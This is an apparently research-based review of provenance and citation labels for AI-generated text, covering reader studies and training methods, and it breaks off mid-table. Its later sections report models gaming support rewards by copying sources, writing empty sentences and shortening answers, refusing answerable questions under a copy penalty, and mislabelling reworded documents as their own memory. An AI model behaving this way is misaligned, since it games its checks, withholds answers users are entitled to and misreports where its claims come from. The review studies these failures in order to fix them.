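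The sources were all real and mostly accurate, so the links were better than the ones readers often get. But when the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not click. Some of that difference may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

### Citations that raise trust without being opened

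Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

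*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a large, representative sample of the US population. Links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised trust in AI search results. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them.

These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who used good sources and measured whether people adopted the AI's answer. In their experiment, sources made people less likely to adopt a wrong answer, but also raised people's confidence in their own answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Good sources can correct some readers, but deep research agents cite many pages that don't support their claims, so there is a real risk that bad sources will reassure readers who never open them.

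### Interfaces that mark new or untraced content

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test of a mark for added content. In its writing tool, InkSync, a model suggests edits to a document and labels those that add information. Each labeled edit carries a warning of "new unverified information" and a button that suggests web searches for checking it. GPT-4's labels matched a human annotator's on 97.5% of 200 sampled edits.

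The researchers asked 35 people to customise travel agency emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, and prompted the model to make errors in about half of its suggestions. People kept 23.4% of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without the warning and the search button, and 43.5% with them. In a separate step, participants audited emails in a view that highlighted the AI's contributions, with new information in a different colour. With both the warnings and the audit, people prevented or detected 73% of the errors.

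This is encouraging, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions despite the warning. The experiment also combined the warning with the search button, so the effect of the mark alone is unknown. Everyone apparently did the task without warnings first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The main results also omit how many accurate suggestions people rejected. If the warning made them discard true additions too, it was less useful than it appears.

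*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) took the opposite approach and marked the text that has a source, by linking phrases in a summary to the original. A phrase without a link may have no basis in the source. The study used medical notes and summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the notes or added something they did not support. Twenty people each answered two questions with the links and two without. The links raised correct answers from 5 of 40 to 28 of 40 and cut the average time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes.

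The questions were deliberately tricky, and the researchers did not report contradictions and extrapolations separately. This matters because the only sign of an extrapolation may be a missing link, which is easier to overlook than a passage that contradicts the text. People were about equally confident with and without the links, despite the large difference in accuracy, so an evaluation that asked only how sure they felt would have missed the benefit.

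Wrong links could reverse the benefit, because they can make an unsupported phrase look sourced. The researchers had experts check 159 links, of which 129 were completely correct and 12 were wrong. In a small test by Ernst and colleagues, readers became faster but less accurate when a model selected the highlights.

The interface in *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and labels the evidence itself. It splits a cited sentence into claims and sorts the evidence on each claim by whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and by whether the cited paper provides the evidence itself or cites another paper for it. Fifteen people, mostly doctoral and medical students, reviewed one claim with this interface and another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers, then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who did not know which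 interface they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 with the new interface and 2.9 with the chatbot.

Participants also recognised more of the evidence after using the new interface (51% against 17%), but the researchers had used that interface to choose the test items, which favoured it. The grades are better evidence, although they come from one grader. The study suggests that experienced readers can use labels for different kinds of evidence when they have ten minutes to examine a single claim, but someone skimming a long report might not use them.

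### When the mark points directly at an error

Marks that identify errors have produced the largest effects. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied claims about visits to an online shop, such as the share of visitors who abandon their carts. Their technique links each number to the steps that produced it. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants saw the claims with these steps, with computer code, or with no explanation, and rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

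| Claims rated | Linked steps | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: all claims correct | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Experiment 2: correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Experiment 2: wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

The linked steps therefore raised ratings of correct claims and lowered ratings of wrong ones, as a good mark should. But in the second experiment, the interface marked each wrong claim and the step that conflicted with it in red, while the code had no such marks. The red marks in effect gave people the answer, so they could account for much of the 2.2-point difference between the linked steps and the code on wrong claims. The marks also caught every error, whereas a real checker would miss some errors and flag some correct claims. The steps were always visible, so participants did not have to look for them. The experiments measured perceived accuracy,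 and the effects may not carry over to decisions.

Kim and colleagues did not test highlighting, although Law and colleagues cite their study as evidence that highlighting inconsistencies reduces overreliance. Three of the study's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about half of the total. People agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues proposed highlighting as a next step, and their result gives a reason to try it, since people still accepted the contradictory answers most of the time.

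### Unmarked errors and ignored warnings

Marking some errors can make the unmarked ones more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found, in an experiment with 5,271 people, that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people rate headlines without a warning as more accurate. Readers seem to take a missing warning as a sign that someone has checked the headline.

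Readers are partly right to trust unmarked text more once a system has flagged unsupported statements. Suppose a source supports 80 of the 100 statements in a report, and the system flags 14 of the other 20 without any false alarms. Of the 86 unmarked statements, 80 are supported, which is 93%, compared with 80% for the whole report. But readers who trust the unmarked text more will also put more trust in the six unsupported statements the system missed.

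None of the experiments on AI text described here tests for this effect. Laban and colleagues did not separately report how people treated errors without a warning, and Law and colleagues left no errors unmarked. The risk is plausible for provenance labels, but its size is unknown. In a second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling some true headlines as verified removed the effect. This suggests labelling supported statements too, which would add more marks to the page but make it clear that an unlabelled statement is unchecked.

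Readers may come to ignore marks that they see too often. In medicine, for example, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit can make people miss an important one. Most experiments on AI text lasted half an hour or less, so they can't show whether the same happens with provenance labels.

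Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings about AI errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one study, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, more specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors. General warnings may fail even before readers get used to them, because readers can't tell from them what to check.

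### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested labels that separate inference from direct support. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table compares such labels, although their review focuses on errors in AI advice and could have missed one. Sarkar and colleagues proposed such labels but have not tested them with readers.

A suitable experiment would give people the same text, written from a sparse source, in one of four versions:

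- no marks
- one mark for everything the source doesn't support
- separate labels for quotation, compression, inference, conclusions with a stated premise, and additions from memory
- the same separate labels, assigned at random

The random version would show whether readers use the information in the labels or just become more careful when they see any label. The main comparison would be between the single mark and the separate labels. A valid inference looks the same as a quotation under the single mark. The separate labels should lead readers to check the reasoning behind inferences without rejecting sound ones.

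To test whether readers use the marks well, some statements labelled as inferences must not follow from the source, and some additions from memory must be false. If every inference were sound and every addition from memory were false, participants could judge the statements by their labels alone. In the versions that are otherwise marked accurately, a few additions should be left unmarked to measure the implied truth effect.

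The experiment should place the source next to the text, let readers choose whether to open it, and use software to record what they read and for how long. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that most studies measure only reliance. The experiment should measure all three by asking readers which statements they doubt, recording which ones they check, and having them make a decision based on the text.

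This study would need more people than most of the studies above. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires roughly 16/*d*² people per group. A medium difference of 0.5 requires 64 per group, while a small one of 0.2 requires 400, or 1,600 across the four versions. If some participants returned each week for a month or two, the study would also show whether they keep using the labels after the novelty wears off.

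## How can a model be trained to label its own statements?

A developer can ask for provenance labels in a prompt, but the results are often poor. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions and one worked example, its labels scored 17.9 out of 100. A much smaller model that they trained for the task scored 51.2. In their method, GenProve, the model first imitates labelled examples, then writes its own answers and receives a score for each one.

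### Imitation, then reinforcement

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a question, some documents and a labeled answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make each token of the answer more probable given the tokens before it. This teaches the format quickly, but every token normally counts equally, so a label of one or two tokens has little influence compared with a thirty-token sentence.

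In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a program scores the answers that the model writes itself. Most of the recent work on citations uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same question, often four or eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
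4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Suppose four answers about Anne Holt receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

Older methods train a second model, the critic, to predict how well the first will do on each question. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the computation a critic needs, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probabilities, because a large change could ruin the model.

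GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. If none of them contains a label for remembered facts, no reward can make that label more common. In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a wrong label in an otherwise good answer becomes more likely too.

### How GenProve labels a sentence

Each factual sentence in a GenProve answer ends with a tag that contains one or more triples. Each triple gives a document number, a sentence number within that document, and the relation between that source sentence and the model's sentence. The relation is quotation, compression or inference, which are three of TROVE's four labels. GenProve drops the fourth, "Others", because it was rare and too vague to train on.

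The training data, called ReFInE, came from a public collection of questions with source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence. Three annotators removed answers that were incomplete, off-topic or badly formatted. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the relation was right, and they corrected or discarded the examples that failed.

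ReFInE contains only about 2,900 answers, since its corpus has 22,138 triples at an average of 7.64 per answer. The paper lists 12,540 "instances" for imitation, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing, but these figures seem to count triples rather than answers. The published percentages of correctly formatted outputs also all fit a test set of 658 answers.

GenProve combines two rewards in the reinforcement stage. One, the content reward, compares each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measures how many words they share in the same order. Sentences that resemble nothing in the reference score zero, and the reward is the average score across the model's sentences.

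The provenance reward works in the other direction. For each reference sentence, the program finds the most similar sentence in the model's answer and compares the two sets of triples. Precision is the share of the model's triples that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference triples that the model gave. Their combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

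Suppose the reference sentence is "Anne Holt, who had outlived her husband, was buried on 3 March 1742", with three triples:

- title page, sentence 0, compression (the year)
- burial entry, sentence 0, compression ("Mar. 3.")
- burial entry, sentence 1, inference ("Buried Anne Holt, widow.")

The model writes the same sentence but gives only two triples, (title page, sentence 0, compression) and (burial entry, sentence 1, compression). Only the first matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. The second triple points to the right sentence but has the wrong relation, so it gets no credit, just like a citation of the wrong page. With the right relation, F1 would be 0.8.

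Neither reward uses the source text. If the model wrote "1743" and kept the correct triples, its provenance reward would be unchanged and its content reward only slightly lower. But a model that cites a different passage that supports the statement equally well loses reward because the reference doesn't list that passage.

### The results, and how much reinforcement added

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve, which starts from the open model Qwen3-8B, with 14 other models. The table shows the label F1 for five systems. It also shows a judge model's scores for each relation and human ratings of the labels overall, both out of 5.

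| System | Label F1 | Quotation | Compression | Inference | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 | 3.83 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 32.5 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 | 3.17 |

Part of the gap between quotation and inference scores may come from missing labels, because the judge gives a zero when a relation in the reference is absent from the model's output. GenProve improved on its base model for both compression and inference, but its inference score of 1.40 still means that most inference labels are wrong or missing.

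GPT-5's F1 probably understates its ability. Human raters rated its labels higher than those of GLM-4.5, whose F1 was more than twice as high. F1 requires an exact match with one set of triples that GPT-4o first proposed, so a model that labels differently but defensibly scores lower. GenProve had learned the dataset's labelling conventions by training on it, while the other models had to infer them from a prompt.

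The researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer, and the judge's score combines text and labels.

| Version | Label F1 | BLEU | Judge's score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 32.5 | 35.6 | 2.25 |
| Imitation only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
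| Imitation, then provenance reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Imitation, then content reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Nearly all the improvement in label F1 came from imitation, which raised it by 18 points. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points, while recall fell slightly. With 658 test answers and no published margin of error, the 0.7-point gain could be chance.

The judge's score rose much more in the second stage, from 2.62 to 3.14, possibly because the examples for reinforcement learning contain more inference and compression than the test set. If the model learned to use those labels more often, the judge would score it higher for covering more relations, while the F1 score, which mostly reflects quotations, would hardly change.

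The last two rows show that reinforcement learning can change the labels a great deal. With the provenance reward alone, F1 reached 60.3, but the wording moved far from the reference. This may be because of how the rewards average their scores. The provenance reward averages over the reference sentences, so it doesn't penalize extra sentences. The content reward averages over the model's own sentences, so a model trained on it alone could leave sentences out without penalty and do well with a very short answer. The two rewards seem to limit each other, which leaves little room for the labels to improve.

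### No label for going beyond the source

GenProve has a more basic limitation for sparse sources, because all three of its labels mean that the source supports the sentence. The annotators removed answers such as "I do not know" from the data, and the experts corrected or removed examples with unsupported statements. The model therefore has no training examples of sentences that go beyond the documents and are identified as doing so.

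Suppose a model could mention the 1538 order to keep registers. The instructions require a tag after every factual sentence, but no correct tag exists for this one. The model can leave the sentence out, break the format or attach a false tag. The content reward pushes the model towards leaving the sentence out, because nothing in the reference answer resembles it. Omitting such sentences suits a medical summary but not a historical reconstruction.

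The inference label could also cover additions. The experts accepted "reasonable commonsense inference" and conclusions that "extend but do not contradict the given evidence". Under those instructions, an annotator could accept the claim that Anne Holt was poor as an inference from her two-shilling fee.

Developers could make the missing examples from ReFInE. If they deleted the source sentences that support part of an answer, that part would become an addition, and they could relabel it "not in the source". They would have to check that no remaining sentence supports it. The label shouldn't be "from memory", because the model may never have known the deleted fact, and training it to state such facts would encourage it to make things up.

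*From Storage to Access* (2026) describes models trained to insert extra facts beside the ones that a search retrieved. GPT-4o judged whether each inserted fact could be derived from the retrieved material and, if not, attributed it to the model's memory. It attributed more than 80% of the inserted facts to memory. This test is easy to run and shows that the models were adding material, but it would also count an invented fact as memory.

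### References that the model writes itself

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate mark for what the model draws from memory. In its example, a user asks which Olivia Rodrigo album includes the songs "vampire" and "obsessed", but the retrieved documents help with only one of the two clues, so the model has to supply the rest from memory.

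The RAEL (Rational Attribution and Elaboration) answer format makes the model review the documents, write down what it already knows, list its references and then answer. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a short passage that the model writes from memory, with a confidence score. The reader can therefore see which parts of the answer rely on a document and which rely on the model's own knowledge.

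A training method called INTRALIGN teaches the format. To set the target confidence for a question, the researchers ask the model that they are going to train to write *k* passages from memory. A checker counts how many contain the known correct answer:

target confidence = passages that contain the correct answer / *k*

If 7 of 10 sampled passages about parish registers gave the correct year, 1538, the target would be 0.7. Repeated sampling is useful because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while its guesses vary between samples. Checking the samples against the correct answer prevents a repeated mistake from producing a high target.

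GPT-4o then writes full responses from the documents and the model's own passages, and the researchers regenerate any response with a wrong answer or an unsupported citation. The target model then writes its own references and answers from GPT-4o's review. Among the responses that pass the checks, the researchers keep the one whose references a judge finds most convincing and concise.

The model then learns only by imitating about 1,000 examples. Because the labels are short, Shen and colleagues give some tokens more weight. For instance, the few tokens in the confidence scores receive as much total weight as all the tokens in the references. On questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer from either memory or the documents, the weighting raised the share of statements supported by their references from 58% to 79%.

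### Are the confidence scores right?

A confidence score is well calibrated if references with a score of 0.7 are true about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. The evaluator sorts *N* references into *M* bins by their stated confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |share true in *B*ₘ − average confidence in *B*ₘ|

where *B*ₘ is one bin, |*B*ₘ| is the number of references in it, and the sum covers all the bins. Suppose a model gives ten references a confidence of 0.9 and seven are true, and gives ten others 0.5 and five are true. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. Zero would be perfect.

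The table shows what INTRALIGN added to Llama 3.1 70B, compared with giving the same model only a prompt and two examples of the format. Shen and colleagues count the model as knowing the answer if it gave that answer at least once during sampling.

| Where the answer is | Accuracy: prompt / trained | Statements their references support: prompt / trained | ECE: prompt / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
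| Documents and memory | 73.1% / 85.7% | 59.8% / 78.8% | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Documents only | 63.4% / 71.3% | 40.6% / 60.3% | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Memory only | 57.3% / 75.6% | 51.6% / 75.7% | 0.12 / 0.09 |

Training clearly improved the answers and the references. It had a smaller effect on calibration, and made it worse when only the documents had the answer, which is when a warning about the model's memory matters most.

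A low ECE doesn't show that the scores are useful. If half of a model's references are true and it gives every one a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but readers can't use the scores to decide which references to check. The training target and the test also measure different things. A passage counts towards the target if it contains the right answer, but a reference counts as true in the test only if every fact in it is correct.

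### Evidence or restatement?

Shen and colleagues call these passages references. When only the trained 70B model's memory contained the answer, self-written references supported the statements that cited them 90% of the time, compared with 62% for extracts from documents. But the model wrote both the statement and the passage, so the two can easily agree even when both are wrong.

One of the paper's baselines shows that this agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In this baseline, the model recites passages from memory and then answers from them. The 70B model got only 2% of the document-dependent questions right, as expected, because the researchers had picked questions it couldn't answer from memory. Yet the recited passages supported 80% of the statements that cited them, even though nearly all the answers were wrong.

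A self-written reference is therefore a restatement of the claim. The confidence score adds some separate information, because its training target comes from repeated attempts and known answers. The reference can also give readers names and dates to look up, but it needs to look different from a quotation, since readers tend to trust an answer more when it has citations. INTRALIGN makes this problem worse by selecting for convincing references. Its judge sees them with the names hidden and rates qualities such as formal tone and richness of evidence, which a false passage can have as easily as a true one.

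The label "from memory" can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes reworded a document and presented it as their own knowledge, which they call plagiarism. They detected this using questions the model couldn't answer from memory. If a reference the model wrote itself contained the correct answer to one of these questions, that answer must almost always have come from the documents. The rate was 14% for the 8B model with only a prompt and 5% after INTRALIGN. For the 70B model, it hardly changed, from 11% to 10.5%. The researchers chose not to penalise this, arguing that a good rewording helps the user. But it makes a provenance label wrong, and their test would be a useful part of the reward.

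A better reference for a remembered fact would be a real document that contains it. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to name the document where they learned a fact, without searching for it. The method continues a model's training on a collection of titled documents and adds artificial exercises. In some exercises, the model is given a document's title and answers questions about its contents, and in others it is given facts from several documents and must cite their titles.

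On questions about scientific papers, these exercises raised a 7B model's share of correct citations from 2.4% to 32.6%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored zero on this task. Two in three of the trained model's citations were still wrong. The wrong ones also look convincing, because the software lets the model cite only titles that exist. A reader would have to open each cited document to find the errors, but would at least have an independent source to check.

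### Choosing the evidence before writing

A model can also choose its evidence before it writes the sentence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into three steps. The model copies out the relevant passages, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group and cites the passages in that group. Few-shot prompts are enough for this, while fine-tuning separate models for the steps gave weaker results.

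In a comparison between the best prompted version and a model that cites whole documents as it writes, people judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence. Both systems used Gemini.

| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cites whole documents | 87.6% | 59 s |
| Answering questions | Selects evidence first | 94.4% | 35 s |
| Summarising several documents | Cites whole documents | 89.3% | 47 s |
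| Summarising several documents | Selects evidence first | 79.9% | 22 s |

Checking was faster because the citations were shorter, averaging 48 tokens per sentence instead of 2,153 for the answers. Short citations also leave less text that could support a sentence, which partly explains the lower score on summaries. Of 109 sentences the annotators found unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one.

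The method prevents the model from attaching a source after writing a sentence, but the model can still draw on the surrounding text in its input and on knowledge stored in its parameters. Every sentence automatically receives a citation, even if it adds a detail that the chosen passages don't contain. In the summaries, about a fifth of the sentences went beyond their cited passages without any marking. A checker that compares each finished sentence with its cited passages could find many of these and mark the extra words.

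### Rewarding support directly

GenProve rewards the model for matching labels that people approved. Other recent methods reward it when its evidence passes a check. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) applies the second approach to questions about tables. The model answers in steps, each listing the row and column of the cells it relies on, so a reader can check a claim such as "Team A had 15 wins" against a particular cell.

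The imitation stage uses 1,000 examples that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Software checked that these had the right format and that the cited cells existed, but not that the cells supported the steps. The GRPO stage then uses the reward

*R* = answer + 0.3 × valid cells + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × brevity + format penalty

where "support" is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the cited cells entail the step. Brevity discourages citing more than three cells in one step, and the format penalty is −1 for an output that the software can't read.

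Across six small models from the Qwen and Llama families, the average support score was 0.224 after imitation and 0.826 after reinforcement learning. Almost all outputs had the right format after imitation alone. Without the support reward, Llama 8B's score fell from 0.972 to 0.031, although the model still cited real cells in the correct format.

Reinforcement learning made far more difference in RSAT than in GenProve, probably because nobody had checked the examples that RSAT's models imitated first. Imitating them taught little more than the format, whereas experts had checked GenProve's examples for support, so imitation could already teach the model good labels. This suggests that careful examples and a good reward can partly replace each other. The same entailment model supplied both RSAT's reward and its main test score, so the models may have learned to satisfy that particular checker.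 Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this and propose a human evaluation, which they have not carried out.

They also conclude that a model must cite while it reasons, because models that added citations after answering produced readable output only 12.7% of the time. That comparison is unfair because those models had no training for the task. Untrained models that cited as they went also managed the format only 38% of the time. These results show that small untrained models struggle with the format, but they don't show that adding citations afterwards is worse in general.

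In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a citation in a scientific paper and give the model a reward of 1 if it finds the cited work and 0 if it doesn't. Training on only 350 passages raised a 4B model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. This reward teaches the model to find a source but not to judge whether the source supports the claim. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes a reward whose largest penalty is for citing a passage number that doesn't exist. This error is easy to detect, and software could also prevent it without any training.

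Some methods reward the steps that lead to the answer. *REFACT* (2026) rewards the model for restating facts as it reasons, with citations to the source. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses separate rewards for adding, dropping and linking pieces of evidence, and applies each one only to the tokens that performed that action. The same approach would suit provenance labels, because a wrong label could then be penalized at the label's own tokens instead of across the whole answer.

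For search agents, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds credit for evidence to the usual reward for a correct answer:

*R* = (1 − *α*) × correct + *α* × correct × evidence

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, "evidence" is a score between 0 and 1, and *α* sets how much the evidence counts. This improves on rewarding the answer alone, because two agents with the same right answer can now receive different rewards. But an agent with a wrong answer gets no reward, however honestly it describes its evidence.

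None of these rewards gives a model credit for marking a statement that is not in its source. RSAT discourages such marking by giving a support score of zero to any step that cites no cells. A model that openly relies on its memory can therefore score no higher on support than one that cites an irrelevant cell.

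## What goes wrong when training rewards supported sentences?

A model can raise its support rate without getting better at using its sources. It can copy sentences from them, write less, make statements so empty that no checker would reject them, or decline to answer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used the support rate as a training reward and recorded which of these shortcuts the models took.

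### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call the other sentences authored, because the model worded them itself. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, *s*_c the support rate of the copied sentences and *s*_a the support rate of the authored ones. The support rate of the whole answer is then

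*R* = ρ*s*_c + (1 − ρ)*s*_a = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of those the model words itself. If the copied share rises from 0.39 to 0.73, *R* rises from 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 0.86 to 0.80 + 0.73 × 0.15 ≈ 0.91, even though the sentences the model words itself are no more reliable than before.

Authored sentences really are supported less often than copied ones. Before this training, the authored sentences of four models failed the reward's checker 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as their copied ones, depending on the dataset. Checkers are more likely to pass text that shares words with the source, which could explain part of this gap. But the people who labelled the RAGTruth dataset also found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and only 1.9% of copied ones.

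Close paraphrase has the same advantage to a lesser degree. When Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the passages, the checker accepted 91% of the most similar third and 75% of the least similar third. Training on this reward therefore favors wording close to the source's, even when the model doesn't copy.

### What the trained models wrote

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that often have several valid answers. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the text.

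| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

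Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum and made the answers much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Copying alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the checker had accepted only about 96% of the sentences the model copied before training. To reach 98.9, the model must also have learned to keep the safest sentences and drop the rest.

Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut. After training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It copied less than 5% of its words and earned a reward of 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5.

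The usual defence against such shortcuts is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. On ELI5, a set of questions asking for simple explanations, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 7% to 76%. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty wouldn't help, because it would reduce both the reward gain and the use of the shortcut without changing which answers score best.

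The copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, by enough that copying is no longer an advantage. Under this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B stopped copying and declined to answer most of the questions. Its average reward was still 92, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported. Across all the models and datasets, nearly half of the refusals under the penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the questions at least in part.

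DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of existing answers, and here the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher support rate. DPO also increased copying, even in a version where the two answers in each pair had almost equal levels of copying.

### Rewards for accurate claims

Rewards that score individual claims lead to similar problems. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the main part of its reward only if a judge model found every claim in an answer supported. Short answers are much more likely to pass this test. If each claim independently has an 85% chance of passing, a 14-claim answer passes about 10% of the time and a 6-claim answer about 38%.

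The model did learn to write less. On questions about supplied documents, the share of answers with every claim supported rose from 35% to 82%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The claims also became more accurate, so the average number of unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 to 0.3. But the average number of supported claims also fell, from about 12 to 6, even though the reward already included a small penalty for uninformative answers.

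Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to reward answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The second was to reward the number of claims directly, which produced more claims but the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

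A model can also fill an answer with true statements that don't address the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checked claims against web searches, so their reward measured truth instead of support from a given source. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The response described him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer about having few details of his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

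In the main experiments, rewarding accuracy (the share of claims that were correct) raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims raised accuracy to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. Rewarding answers that a judge preferred to the original model's did help. Combined with the accuracy reward, it gave 68.1% accuracy and a 54.4% preference rate.

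The accuracy reward alone didn't make these answers drastically shorter, and the number of correct claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues divided the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a fully correct answer scores only 1/2 if it makes one claim but 50/51 if it makes fifty.

### Credit only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests: it isn't copied, the checker rejects it when given only the question, and the checker accepts it when given the passages. With their settings, the credit for a sentence that passes the first two tests works out as

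credit = 1 + log₂ *p* if *p* > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where *p* is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A probability of 0.9 earns 0.85 and a probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, so the model gains most from sentences the checker is sure about.

The second change is that ASC compares each sentence's credit with the average over all the sentences in all the answers sampled for the same question. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence has a credit of 0, so training can never make it more likely, however good the rest of its answer is. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, which hardly separates good sentences from copied ones. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it would have raised 72% of the copied ones and 76% of the authored, informative and supported ones.

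The researchers trained four models on two datasets and tested them on those two and three others. The table shows the results for two of the models on the three datasets not used in training. Errors are the authored sentences that a separate judge model found unsupported.

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B: errors | Qwen3.5-9B: supported authored sentences per answer | Llama 3.1 8B: errors | Llama 3.1 8B: supported authored sentences per answer |
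|---|---|---|---|---|
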